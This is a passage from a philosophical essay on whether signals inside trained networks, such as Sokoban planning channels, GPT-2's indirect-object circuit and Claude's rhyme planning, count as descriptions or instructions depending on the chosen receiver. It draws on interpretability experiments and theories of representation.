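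Adding the vector made no difference to how often the agent sought the cheese. We would expect this if the vector registers that the cheese is there, since the network has already registered it, but it could also mean that an instruction was already at full strength. When the replacement values came from a maze with cheese far from the top-right corner, the agent ignored the indicated position, just as it often ignores real cheese that far away. This fits either a description that the later layers weigh against other things or a weak instruction that the pull of the corner overrides. I think these results slightly favour "the cheese is there", but they don't rule out "go there".

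A better experiment, based on the formula, would change the sign of u. Researchers could train a new network on two kinds of maze. In mazes with a blue border, reaching the cheese earns the agent 10 points, as before. In those with a red border, it loses 10 points for reaching the cheese, and the reward is at an exit elsewhere. Researchers would then find the cheese channels and edit them to mark a square in a side branch, keeping the sender, signal and receiver the same throughout. If the edit creates a false belief about the cheese, the agent should enter the branch when the border is blue and keep out when it is red. If the edit creates a goal of reaching the square, the agent should enter the branch whatever the border colour.

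A clear result would apply to the new network but not necessarily to the original, because training on red mazes might itself produce a purely descriptive signal. The original network only had to use the cheese's position to go there, so nothing in its training could have separated "the cheese is there" from "go there". For that network, "both" may be the right answer and not just a sign that we lack evidence.

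### A plan or a forecast

In Sokoban, the agent pushes four boxes onto four targets. It can't pull them, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent network trained on this game. A recurrent network passes some of its activations on to its own next step. This one runs through its three layers three times before each move, and it has no built-in model of how the game works.

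Bush and colleagues trained linear probes (simple classifiers) on the network's activations. For each square, the probes predict the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, or "never" in either case. The labels come from what the agent later does, so the probes are trained to find forecasts, but Bush and colleagues also call the results the agent's plan. The same later behaviour fits both descriptions, because the forecast "the box will go right from here" comes true exactly when the agent carries out the instruction "push the box right from here".

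To test whether these activations influence behaviour, they built levels with a short route and a long route. They added the probe's vector for "never" along the short route and a vector for the correct direction at the start of the long route. When they did this in the last layer, the agent solved the level by the long route in 98.8 per cent of cases where the routes were for the agent, and 80.6 per cent where they were for a box. With random vectors of similar size, the figures were 27.8 and 4.1 per cent.

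This is strong evidence that the network uses the activations, but, as in the maze, it doesn't settle what their content is. Adding "never" to the short route might cancel an instruction to go that way, produce a false forecast that the agent won't go that way, or produce a false description of the route as blocked. Any of these would lead the agent to take the long route.

Shea's definitions give a reason to read the plans as instructions rather than forecasts. They don't count an instruction as a description of its own success, so a forecast that comes true only because the network acts on it would not count as descriptive. The network also formed plans in levels with no agent. A forecast for those levels should have been "never" for every square, since nobody was there to push anything. But training had not included such levels, so the plans could be an error. They might also describe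 something else, such as which routes would work.

### From the plan to the next move

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a separately trained network of the same design and could read much of its plan without probes. Of its 96 channels, 59 are "path channels". A high value in one of these at a square means that a box or the agent will move in that channel's direction when it gets there. The box channels pass their routes to the agent channels, which also compute how to reach the box. Another set of channels extracts the next move at the agent's square, and a further set copies it across the whole grid for the output to read.

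This chain offers several places to draw a boundary. The researchers edited each group of channels to make the agent take a different move. They succeeded in 99.7 per cent of cases with the last set, 86.3 per cent with the box channels and only 53.2 per cent with the agent channels, which matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. Probes did worse than the channels, at 82.5 per cent for box movements and 20.7 per cent for agent movements. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes also rely on channels that merely correlate with the plan. A probe can therefore forecast well without finding exactly the signal the network uses. Finding a good forecast may also be easier than finding that signal. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave AI research agents the question that Bush and colleagues had studied. On average the agents recovered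 8.33 of the paper's 11 findings, and they did better on the findings from probes than on those from interventions.

The last set of channels counts as an instruction under Zollman's test, because it almost determines the next move and the same pattern can occur on many boards. Under Ward's condition it is only a trigger, because it always produces the same movement.

Whether a box channel's signal is closer to a description or an instruction depends on how many steps we include in the receiver. Suppose the channel for "right" is active at a square that the box won't reach for another five moves. If the receiver is only the rest of the network's processing before the current move, the signal leaves that move largely open, because the next move comes from the agent's own square. The signal is then closer to a description, perhaps that a good route runs right from that square. If the receiver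 also includes the later steps, up to when the box leaves the square, the act is the push that moves it off. The signal is then closer to an instruction, because it does a lot to settle that push and many boards could have produced it. It can also have goal content, because the agent may have to walk around the box in different ways to push it right. By Zollman's test, a longer receiver moves this signal towards instruction, whereas a wider receiver in the lamp network moved m towards description.

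Taufeeque and colleagues also suggest that the path channels work somewhat like value estimates. Targets produce positive activation and obstacles produce negative activation. Both spread back along a route, and where two directions compete at a square, the stronger one suppresses the other. This resembles Butlin's case of a state that could be a value estimate or an instruction of a certain strength. But the activations don't fall as routes get longer, which counts against the value reading. The agent loses 0.1 points per move, so a good estimate should be lower for longer routes. The network tends to choose short routes because they connect the box to the target sooner.

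### Messages from earlier steps

In a recurrent network, the sender and receiver can be the same components at different times. A layer passes its activations to itself on the next run, and the last layer passes its activations back to the first. To define a cut, we therefore have to say which components belong to each side at which time steps.

The network relies heavily on messages from earlier steps. Taufeeque and colleagues removed what the path channels carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute their values from everything else. The share of levels it solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced the share by 10.5 per cent, while doing it to a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3 per cent.

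The whole Sokoban board is visible at every step, so a later step already has all the information about the current position that an earlier step could send. It lacks the results of the earlier step's calculations, whereas the receiver in Lewis's lantern example lacks a fact about the world. Extra time to calculate improves the network's plans. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps at the start, the probes' readings matched its later actions steadily better. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that the agent sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to calculate. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) reports that, with a small amount of computation per step, the best Sokoban network with recurrence across steps had four layers, while the best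 one without it had eight. This suggests that earlier steps can do work that would otherwise require extra layers.

If the message contains the results of calculation, "this route works" and "take this route" are better candidates for its content than "the box is here". The later steps seem to use it in both ways. They treat it as an instruction when they take the next move from it. They also extend the route from squares the box has not reached yet, which is useful only if the box is going to get there. Like Shea's motor command for raising an arm, the already planned part of the route both directs the box to a square and describes it as about to arrive there.

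The network also keeps the message up to date. After a move, the new image of the board cancels the activation for that move. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, separate long-term channels store the later push until the earlier one is over. An activation in a long-term channel could be an instruction for later or a forecast, since both would have to be stored this way, but it can't be an instruction to push now.

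To separate these readings, researchers would have to break the link between what the agent chooses and what happens. They could train a network of the same design on levels with conveyor squares, which carry any box one square down whatever the agent does. This would help in some levels, and in others the agent would have to work around it. The signal would be the box channels at the conveyor square, the sender would be all processing up to a chosen step, and the receiver would be all later processing until the box leaves the square. If the channels represent where boxes will go, the "down" channel should be active at the conveyor even when that movement is unhelpful. If they carry only instructions, it should stay inactive, because there is nothing for the agent to do. Activity in the "down" channel would be good evidence of descriptive content, but the same channel could still carry instructions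 at ordinary squares, so the researchers would also have to edit it there and check whether the agent still pushed the box down from different starting positions.

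## Do signals in language models change class with the reader chosen?

A language model acts outwardly by producing the next word, and over many steps it writes whole lines of text. Inside the model, an attention head acts by attending to one position rather than another. So the act that goes with a signal can be a shift of attention, a word or a line, depending on which receiver we choose.

### How GPT-2 small avoids the wrong name

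In indirect object identification, the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found that GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher probability than the repeated one in 99.3 per cent of such sentences. The right name's score is higher by 3.56 on average, which makes it about 35 times as probable (e^3.56 ≈ 35). *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower accuracy of 79.7 per cent, probably because it counts any word other than the right name as an error.

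Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads and sorted them into seven classes. The "S" in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John.

| Class | Number of heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | At "went", add a vector that depends on "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", attend to "went", the word after the first |
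| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At "to", attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers away from that name |
| Name movers | 3 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its probability |
| Negative name movers | 2 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and lower its probability |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over if the name movers stop working |

The evidence for the connections comes from path patching, a method that the researchers themselves describe in terms of a "sender" and "receivers". It has four steps:

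1. Run the model on the original sentence and on one with three unrelated names, and record what every head produces.
2. Run the original again, but give the sender its output from the other sentence and hold all the other heads at their original outputs.
3. Record what now reaches the receiver.
4. Run the original once more, changing only the receiver's input to the recorded value, and see how far the preference for "Mary" falls.

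When the senders were the four S-inhibition heads and the receivers were the queries of the name movers, the name movers attended more to "John" and less to "Mary". This is good evidence that the signal affects the name movers, but it doesn't show that this is the right place to draw the boundary, because researchers must choose the sender and receiver beforehand. The test also includes more than the sender and receiver. Step 2 recalculates any MLPs between them, so a "direct" path can run through several MLPs, and step 4 measures the effect at the model's output rather than at the receiver.

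L4H11, which helps make "Potter" more probable in the Harry Potter example, is also one of the two previous-token heads in the "John" example. There, later heads use the match found by the induction heads to detect that "John" has already occurred, which makes "John" less probable at the end of the sentence. If the receiver is an induction head, we can describe L4H11's vector in both texts as a record of the previous token. But if the receiver is the rest of the network, "copy from here" describes the vector only in the Harry Potter text.

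### "Do not attend there"

The S-inhibition heads pass on two signals. The token signal depends on which name occurs twice, and the position signal depends on where that name first occurred. To measure each of them, Wang and colleagues replaced the four heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Putting random names in the same places scrambled the token signal but kept the position signal. Swapping the first "John" with "Mary" reversed the position signal but kept the token signal. The difference in score between the right name and the wrong one was then roughly

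2.31·S_pos + 0.99·S_tok

where S_pos is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one, and S_tok is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, scrambled or reversed token signal. When they reversed both signals, the measured difference was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, combines two readings of these signals when it states that they "inform other components in the model to avoid" the token and position of the subject. The word "inform" suggests that the signals describe which name occurred twice, while "to avoid" suggests that they are an instruction.

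Zollman's test shows how the choice of receiver affects a signal's class. Suppose the names in the test sentences come from a list of 100, and the position signal is always accurate and has the value for "the second name is the repeated one". If the receiver is a name mover's attention, the act is to attend to the first or second name, and the signal determines which. If the receiver is the entire remaining network, the act is to produce the next word, and the signal leaves all 100 names equally likely.

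| Receiver | Act | States: which of the two names occurs twice | States: the same, plus what the names are |
|---|---|---|---|
| A name mover's attention | Attending to the first or second name | No label (perfect information about both) | Directive |
| The rest of the network | The next word | Descriptive | No label (perfect information about neither) |

These are the same four results as in the lamp network, but for a signal that a trained model uses. The longer list of states suits a wide sender, which reads the names as well as their order. We could again avoid some of the changes by listing acts differently. If we describe the wide receiver's act as "copying the first name", the signal determines that act too, and the second row matches the first. But training scores the model on the word it predicts, not on how it finds that word, which is some reason to list acts by word.

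The token signal is more one-sided, conveying much more to the rest of the network about the state than about the act. The value for "John" identifies which of 100 names was repeated, giving log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, about the state. It excludes only one of the 100 possible next words, giving log₂(100/99), or about 0.01 bits, about the act.

Shea's test gives the signals both descriptive and directive content without requiring us to choose a receiver. The signals help the model succeed by turning attention away from "John", and this helps because "John" is the name that has occurred twice. Millikan's test also gives them both kinds of content. Changing the receiver changes what the signals direct from a shift of attention to a choice of word, but their content is still partly directive.

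The details of the descriptive content are less certain. Wang and colleagues thought that the position signal mostly concerned the distance between the two occurrences of the repeated name, because adding text before the sentence made no difference. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that the signal instead depends on whether the repeated name comes after "and", as "John" does in "Mary and John". In most of the test sentences, the name that comes second is also the one after "and". So researchers could know for two years how the signal affected the name movers without knowing what it was about.

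### Channels between heads

*Talking Heads*, by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, reports that these signals occupy very little of the residual stream. The researchers split each head's weight matrix into components, each of which writes along a single line, and found that one or two components account for most of the link between an S-inhibition head and the name mover L9H9. They then replaced the output of the S-inhibition head L8H10 with points on one such line. Points on one side made L9H9 avoid the first name, and points on the other side the second. Because the researchers set the output directly, this effect did not depend on how L8H10 processed the sentence.

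Edits to a small subspace can mislead because they may work by a route the model doesn't normally use. As a check, Merullo and colleagues swapped the values in these channels between nearly identical sentences. This removed 97.5 per cent of the model's preference for the right name but switched the answer in only 35 per cent of cases. The channels are therefore important but are not the whole mechanism. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) also reports low-dimensional signals between heads in GPT-2 that affect this task.

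With only two names, "avoid the first" and "attend to the second" have the same effect, so we can't use the task to find out which instruction a name mover gets. Merullo and colleagues used a task with more options, which can distinguish the two instructions. They gave the model a list of objects, then the same list in a different order with one missing, and the model had to supply the missing object. Varying one component was enough to move L9H9's attention to the first or last object, but not to the others. When they varied three components together, different regions of that three-dimensional space made L9H9 attend to different places in the list. Choosing the region for the right answer raised accuracy on lists of three objects from 64 to 86 per cent. With around ten objects, the regions became small and broke up.

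So the three components together work more like "attend to the third item" than "avoid the first", although the S-inhibition heads still attend to the objects that have already occurred twice. This comparison changes both the signal and the boundary, because it compares the state of one component with the combined state of three.

*Talking Heads* doesn't report a similar channel for L4H11. No single component stood out in L4H11's link to the induction head L5H5, so the signal between them may be spread over more directions.

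A head can also contain more than one reader. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes a mechanism in which later heads use a pointer and an address to find an answer, and then retrieve it. Their queries align with the subspace used to locate the answer, and their values align with the subspace that holds it. If the reader is the part of the head that does the matching, the pointer could equally mean "the answer is there" or "look there", because that part does nothing else. The pointer affects the part that moves the answer only through the resulting attention.

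### Grouping the heads

Since the heads in a class do similar things, we could treat the whole class as the receiver. For the three name movers this changes little, because each attends mainly to "Mary" and copies it. But it isn't clear where the class ends. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three, the difference in score fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over. Of the eight they selected as backups, four behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and two attend mainly to "John". If the receiver includes the backups, "attend to Mary" no longer describes how every member responds.

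*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) identifies 21 more heads in GPT-2 small whose weights copy names. Only six of them are among the eight backup name movers. The paper also reports that every name mover and negative name mover can perform many other operations. "Name mover" therefore describes a head's role in this task, and a different task might group the same heads differently.

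The negative name movers also attend to "Mary", but they make it less probable. If the S-inhibition signal steers them too, as seems likely, the same shift of attention has opposite effects on the next word in the two groups of readers. If we treated both groups as one receiver and counted only their net effect, the signal's content for that receiver might be "say Mary", though it couldn't be for every head in it.

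With the backup heads, the model still produces "Mary" when the usual route fails. This would help meet Ward's condition for goal content only if the S-inhibition signal activated the backups, and there is no evidence that it does. Wang and colleagues suspect that the backups result from dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of the network so that the rest learns to work without them. If so, they are more like the motoneuron's spare junctions than like an animal reaching around an obstacle.

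The largest grouping treats the whole circuit as one part. The S-inhibition signal then can't be classified, because it is internal to that part and no longer passes between a sender and a receiver. Only the input text and the output vector for "Mary" cross the boundary. This grouping is less attractive because isolating the circuit alters the signal, at least on sentences in which both names occur twice. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that on these sentences, the S-inhibition head L8H6 attends about equally to the second occurrence of each name in the full model, but more than twice as much to the subject's in the isolated circuit. More than one circuit can also do the task, so "the whole circuit" doesn't identify a unique part.

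### A rhyme chosen before the line

A planned rhyme is a longer-range signal, since its effects can extend over a whole line. Given "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the word "rabbit" back through the features of a transcoder. They found that features for the sound at the end of the first line had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers found planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have missed the plan.

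They then edited the features at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" led the model towards the ending "habit" and changed earlier words in the line to fit. In 25 other poems, they activated the features for "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended in that word 70 per cent of the time. One poem originally rhymed "light" with "night", but activating "green" changed its second line to "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In the poem where they compared edits at different positions, the edit worked only at the line break.

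Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, report a similar case in the later model Claude Sonnet 4.5. After a line ending in "night", the model planned to end the next line with "fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" in its activations changed the line's last two words from "coming fight" to "morning light".

As with the maze and Sokoban, we can't tell from redirecting the model whether the signal is a forecast ("this line will end in 'rabbit'") or an aim ("end this line in 'rabbit'"), but the choice of receiver affects which reading is more natural. Suppose the signal is the activity of the "rabbit" features at the line break, and the receiver is only the processing that chooses the word "like". That processing doesn't produce the last word of the line. It uses the planned ending much as it would use any other fact about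 the text, and "like a" is a good choice only if a suitable noun follows. For this receiver, the forecast is the more natural reading. The signal also leaves the next word largely open, because that word depends on what the line already contains.

A wider receiver includes all the processing up to the end of the line, along with the words the model writes and then reads back. The last word is now one of the receiver's acts, and the signal usually determines it. If we distinguish acts by the last word, the signal comes close to being directive under Zollman's test, because many different first lines could have led to the same plan. There is also a strong case that the signal has goal content under Ward's condition. Its contribution is specific, since a different planned word gives a different ending, and the model reaches that ending through whatever wording suits the poem. This is better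 evidence of goal content than the backup name movers provide, because here the signal itself affects the intermediate steps.

On Shea's account, the signal for the planned word can carry both an instruction and a forecast, as the motor command for raising an arm does. It causes the line to end with that word, and the processing that chooses earlier words relies on the line ending that way. The forecast's truth helps explain success even apart from the signal's role in causing the ending, because the earlier words "like a" would suit the line equally well if something else had fixed the ending.

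A signal's class may also depend on training history. In the first stage of training, a language model predicts existing text. Its predictions cannot change how a poet's line ends, so a "rabbit" state at the preceding line break can lower the loss only by forecasting the ending accurately. When the model writes its own poem, the same state helps to cause the ending. Further training on the model's own writing could then give the state the function of producing that ending. If content depends on function, the state could begin as a description and later become an instruction as well, even if the vector stays the same. To classify the state now, we would need to know which stage of training formed or maintained it.

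### Signals with many readers

Other signals may have readers all over the network. Gurnee and colleagues looked for such signals with a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, it estimates how a small change in the residual stream affects the final layer at the same position and at later ones:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ,t is the stream vector at layer ℓ and position t, and E is the average over positions and a thousand texts. Combining J_ℓ with the unembedding gives one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. The direction for "France" makes the model, on average, more likely to produce "France" at that position or later. Only about 25 of these directions are noticeably active at any one position, and they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the stream.

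The main test for multiple readers exchanges two of these directions. If c contains the strengths of "France" and "China" in the vector h, and V contains their two directions, the edited vector is

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where σ swaps the two strengths. Everything else in h stays the same. The researchers made this exchange in sentences about the capital of France, the language most people speak there and the continent it is on, and the model gave the answers for China. Altogether they tried 16 such questions, four each about countries, months, animals and numbers. The exchange put the expected answer first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and worst for numbers, and failures were most common where the original concept was only weakly active.

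For countries, this resembles Zollman's a-equilibrium, in which several receivers respond differently to the same message. If the four country questions are equally common and have different answers, the "China" direction identifies the country but leaves four possible answers, so it counts as descriptive under Zollman's test. If there were only one question, the direction would also determine the answer and would get no label.

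But the four questions may not correspond to four receivers. One component could read both the country and the question, as the receiver in Chen's game consults z. The experiment can't distinguish one receiver from four, because it made the exchange at every position and across many layers. In both cases the country alone doesn't determine the answer, so the signal is descriptive, but only one case involves many readers.

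Some of the signals in this format look more like instructions. In another experiment, the model saw a series of choices between A and B that ended in A, along with a statement that the last outcome had made it happy or sad. It had to repeat its choice if happy and switch if sad. A direction for "repeat" became active in the first case and one for "switch" in the second, and swapping them reversed the model's choice. "Switch" seems to be an instruction rather than a description, although a signal meaning "switching is the right strategy here" would predict the same results. So a signal isn't necessarily a description just because it is in a shared format with many possible readers.

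### Does any reader have priority?

A signal with this many uses may have no privileged receiver. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim this, but some of their measurements support it. They measured how strongly the next MLP responds to different directions of the same length. In the middle layers, it responded about ten times as strongly to a typical Jacobian-lens direction as to a random one, but about equally to random directions and directions that single neurons write. A few neurons could produce a strong response, but a second analysis found that the lens directions also connect to more neurons. With so many possible readers, a component's position next to the signal is a poor reason to choose it as the receiver.

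Other results show that the possible readers differ. In one experiment, researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French" at the question. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered "French", and when asked for an author who wrote in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when the task was to continue the passage, it continued in Spanish, and it still detected an inserted French sentence. The "Spanish" direction was about as active in these two tasks as in the others, so later processing can fail to use a signal that is available to it.

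In another case, the task determined whether there was a signal. When the model continued a text with lines of equal length, it broke its own lines in the right place, but directions for numbers were absent. When the model was asked how long a line was, those directions appeared, and replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed one answer from 46 to 65. The same replacement did not change where the model broke its lines. The network must have some information about length in both tasks, but apparently in different states, so which state represents the length depends on which use we have in mind.

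The method also gives one receiver priority, because it selects directions by their average effect on the words the model produces. It would miss a signal with many readers but little effect on those words. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, therefore describe the discovery as a "reportable" part of the model's activity. But the "France" and rhyme experiments show that the directions also have uses beyond immediate report.

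Some readers may only pass a signal on. Gurnee and colleagues identified the 1 per cent of middle-layer heads that best copy these directions from one position to another. When they disabled these heads, the rate at which the model could report a concept planted in its activations fell from 0.54 to 0.09. The model's most likely next word in ordinary text changed at only 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent when randomly chosen heads were disabled. Reporting a planted concept therefore depends on these heads far more than most word prediction does. It is unclear whether the heads are receivers or part of the channel, because they mainly copy the signal elsewhere.

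Researchers could use path patching to test the readers one at a time, exchanging "France" and "China" only in what reaches a particular head or MLP and checking which of the four answers change. If the same components mattered for every question, the signal would have one main receiver, with the question as a second input. Otherwise it would have several receivers, and its label under Zollman's test would again depend on whether we averaged their responses or joined them.

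## What must a part do to count as a receiver?

Path patching can show which components respond to a signal, but responding isn't enough to make a component a receiver. Butlin argues that Millikan's theory counts too many things as representations, and uses a flintlock pistol as an example. Pulling the trigger makes a flint strike a spark, which makes the powder explode. The powder's function is to explode when a spark touches it, but it would be odd to call the spark a message to the powder. If every component that responds to a signal were a receiver, almost any cut through a network would have one.

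A modest further requirement is that a receiver can tell signals apart. Viera's *Representation Without Informative Signalling* gives the example of a cancer that turns nearby brain tissue blue. The colour carries information about the cancer, but the brain doesn't transmit that information, because the colour has no direct influence on other regions. Similarly, a vector in the residual stream can carry information but have no direct influence on a component whose weights ignore its direction. The requirement rules out such a component as a receiver of that vector, but it doesn't rule out the gunpowder.

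### Competent and flexible receivers

The philosopher Rosa Cao proposed two stricter requirements in 2012. A receiver must be competent, meaning it can get rewards from its environment by acting on the signals, and it must have some flexibility in how it responds to them. She applied these requirements to candidate signals in the brain, such as action potentials (the electrical pulses of nerve cells) and neurotransmitters, and to candidate receivers ranging from single cells to assemblies of neurons. She concluded that signals between single neurons have very little meaning, if any, and that only a whole organism can receive genuine representations of the world.

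Hutto and Myin quote some of Cao's reasons in *Evolving Enactivism*. The world of a sender and receiver at this scale would be "claustrophobically small", and the signal would mean something like "I'm active! I'm active!" Cao thinks we should stop saying that a neuron represents a small piece of the outside world, even though its activity may correlate well with it. She compares the neuron to the man in John Searle's Chinese Room, who follows rules for answering Chinese messages without understanding them. The neuron responds to local regularities and rewards, which evolution has coordinated with what matters to the organism.

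Cao holds that any content a single neuron's signals have concerns the neuron's immediate surroundings, not the outside world. Her argument is an inexact precedent for the idea that content depends on the unit we choose. In her argument, changing the unit changes what a signal is about and how much meaning it has, but she doesn't argue that it turns a description into an instruction. Changing the unit also changes the signal itself, because any one set of neurons contributes only a little to what the whole organism receives.

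Cao's conclusion is also disputed. Rathkopf, in *What kind of information is brain information?*, argues that it is an oversimplification to attribute meaning only to high levels of organisation in the nervous system. Hutto and Myin instead extend her verdict on single neurons to all neural activity. They think brain states can covary with things in the world and influence behaviour without having any content.

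The immediate surroundings of an induction head in GPT-2 small are the residual stream. By Cao's reasoning, L4H11's vector would then mean something like "this direction is active here" when that head is the receiver. It would mean "the previous token was 'Harry'" only for a wider receiver that includes the model's output.

However, a head learns differently from Cao's neuron. The neuron gets local rewards that happen to be coordinated with distant ones, while training adjusts a head's weights according to their calculated effect on the model's final prediction, without a local reward as a proxy. This weakens the case for limiting the head's content to the stream. But it doesn't make the head competent, because a head can affect the prediction only with the help of other components, and the same output could improve the prediction with one set of later components and worsen it with another.

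A part of a trained network can be flexible even though its weights stay fixed while the network runs, because a fixed rule can respond to the same signal in different ways if it has a second input. For instance, the lamp network's controller responds to the same signal by putting the switch up or down, depending on the wiring. Similarly, an induction head attends to "Potter" when the current token is "Harry" and should attend to it much less when the current token is some other word, even though L4H11's vector is the same in both cases.

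Cao's requirement may be even easier to satisfy than this. Butlin says Cao would find some flexibility in how the kidneys respond to the hormone vasopressin, because a different molecule could have had that role if evolution had gone differently. By that standard, every trained component is flexible, since a different training run could have matched it to a different direction in the stream.

In *Signaling in the Brain* (2014), Cao compares other possible units. If the brain's function is to process signals, its functional units are whatever sends and receives them. Neurons are the usual choice, but Cao notes that synapses, the junctions between neurons, fit better with the view that action potentials are signals. Astrocytes, which are non-neuronal brain cells, may also signal.

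The closest thing to a synapse in a transformer is probably one of a head's three inputs (queries, keys or values), where one set of weights reads the residual stream. A boundary there is clearer than one around the whole head, because a signal that enters through the keys affects only where the head attends. A smaller unit may have a clearer boundary, but it can do less with the signal. The step that matches queries to keys can do less than the whole head, and the head can do less than the whole model.

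### Receivers that can act independently

Butlin argues that the receiver of a representation is typically an active system, one that can act without that particular input. He contrasts two cases. When the blood becomes too concentrated, the brain releases vasopressin, which makes the kidneys return more water to the blood. We can explain this process completely in terms of causes and functions, and saying that vasopressin represents the state of the blood adds nothing. When some ants detect an alarm chemical, they rush towards its source. But ants also run and turn for many other reasons, so explaining how an ant runs doesn't explain how it comes to run at the right moment, and talk of representation helps explain the latter.

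This independence is hard to define. It is not enough that the receiver can respond to the signal in more than one way. Butlin's counterexample is a silk tree, which closes its leaves at night when a chemical acts on the joint at the base of each leaf. If the tree also made a substance that sometimes blocked the chemical, the joint would have two responses but would be just as passive. This counts against relying on the induction head's flexibility, since its query might only block or admit the effect of L4H11's vector. Nor is it enough that the receiver can respond in the same way without the signal, since a second hormone with the same effect as vasopressin would give the kidneys that ability without making them any more active.

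Butlin proposes that a receiver is active if neither of two mechanisms is a component of the other. The first is the narrowest mechanism whose function includes behaving differently when the signal occurs. The second is the narrowest mechanism whose function is to generate the resulting behaviour. In the ant, the system that detects the alarm is separate from the motor system. In the silk tree, the chemical acts on channels in the cells of the joint, and the whole joint moves the leaf, so the detecting mechanism is part of the generating one. Butlin offers this as a sufficient condition and leaves open whether every representation must meet it.

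Whether an attention head passes depends on how the signal enters and what we count as the act. L4H11's vector enters an induction head through the keys. If the act is copying "Potter", the queries and keys detect the signal, while the value and output weights do the copying. Neither set of weights contains the other, so the head seems to pass. If the act is attending to "Potter", the head fails because the same matching step detects the signal and generates the act. The head also fails for any signal that enters through its values, because the weights that detect that signal help generate the output.

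It is doubtful that a head's copying weights pass the test, because one could argue that a head copies nothing without attention, so the narrowest mechanism that copies is the whole head. The ant's motor system also needs an input, but several other systems can supply it, whereas a head's copying weights can act only on what that head's own matching step selects.

Butlin finds a similar problem in the human brain. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex can represent how rewarding an outcome would be, and the brain uses it to calculate the value of possible actions. If we count this calculation as the behaviour, it is doubtful whether there are two separate mechanisms. The condition seems to hold if we instead count the movement the person finally makes, because choosing an action is separate from carrying it out. So we have to decide what the receiver's behaviour is before we can use the condition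 to find where the receiver ends, and that decision already largely determines the boundary.

Viera questions whether representation needs a receiver of this kind. In mammals, a small region of the hypothalamus keeps a daily rhythm. In one experiment, rats learned to expect heat at a certain time of day and lowered their body temperature beforehand, but rats with damage to this region did so at the wrong times. Viera argues that the circadian system represents the time of day and controls behaviour accordingly, but doesn't send signals whose content is the time. If this is right, a state in a network could also have content even when no component qualifies as its receiver. This would favour a test like Shea's, which doesn't require a receiver.

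### Co-adaptation under one loss

Planer and Godfrey-Smith emphasise co-adaptation, in which the sender's and receiver's rules each partly explain the other. When natural selection or reinforcement learning produces co-adaptation, the behaviours have to occur and have real effects, while a rational agent can respond to behaviour it only imagines. Gradient descent partly resembles both, because it runs the network as it is and then calculates the effects of small weight changes without trying them.

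The difficulty is that gradient descent adjusts both sides of every cut. Suppose three components in a row multiply their input x by weights a, b and c. The output is abcx, the right output is x, and the loss is ½(abcx − x)². If x is always 1 or −1, the gradients for the three weights are

- (abc − 1)bc for a
- (abc − 1)ac for b
- (abc − 1)ab for c

Training moves each weight against its gradient. Suppose a and b are 1, c is ½ and each step is a tenth of the gradient. The gradient for a is then −0.25, so a rises by 0.025. If c had been −½, the gradient for a would have been 0.75, and a would have fallen by 0.075. The first and last components therefore each affect how the other changes, whether we place the cut after the first component or after the second.

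The same is true of L4H11 and its readers, and of any other cut in a larger network. If training adjusts both sides of the cut and the signal affects the loss, the two sides shape each other.

Planer and Godfrey-Smith also describe a computer search of hundreds of thousands of signalling games, in which the degree of common interest strongly predicted whether communication could last. In a network trained on a single loss, all the parts share an objective, so this result favours signalling equally at every cut. If two networks each had their own reward, the separate rewards would give us a boundary between them.

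Requiring co-adaptation excludes some cases. Godfrey-Smith distinguishes signals from cues, which are signs that nothing produces for a reader, such as clouds that someone uses to predict the weather. How a cue forms doesn't depend on how anyone uses it. The image of a maze is a cue for the maze network, because mazes don't change to suit the network. The Sokoban network's activations are also cues for the probes that Bush and colleagues trained on them, because that training left the network's weights unchanged. A probe can therefore show that information about the agent's future moves is present, but it is not a receiver whose responses could give that information its content.

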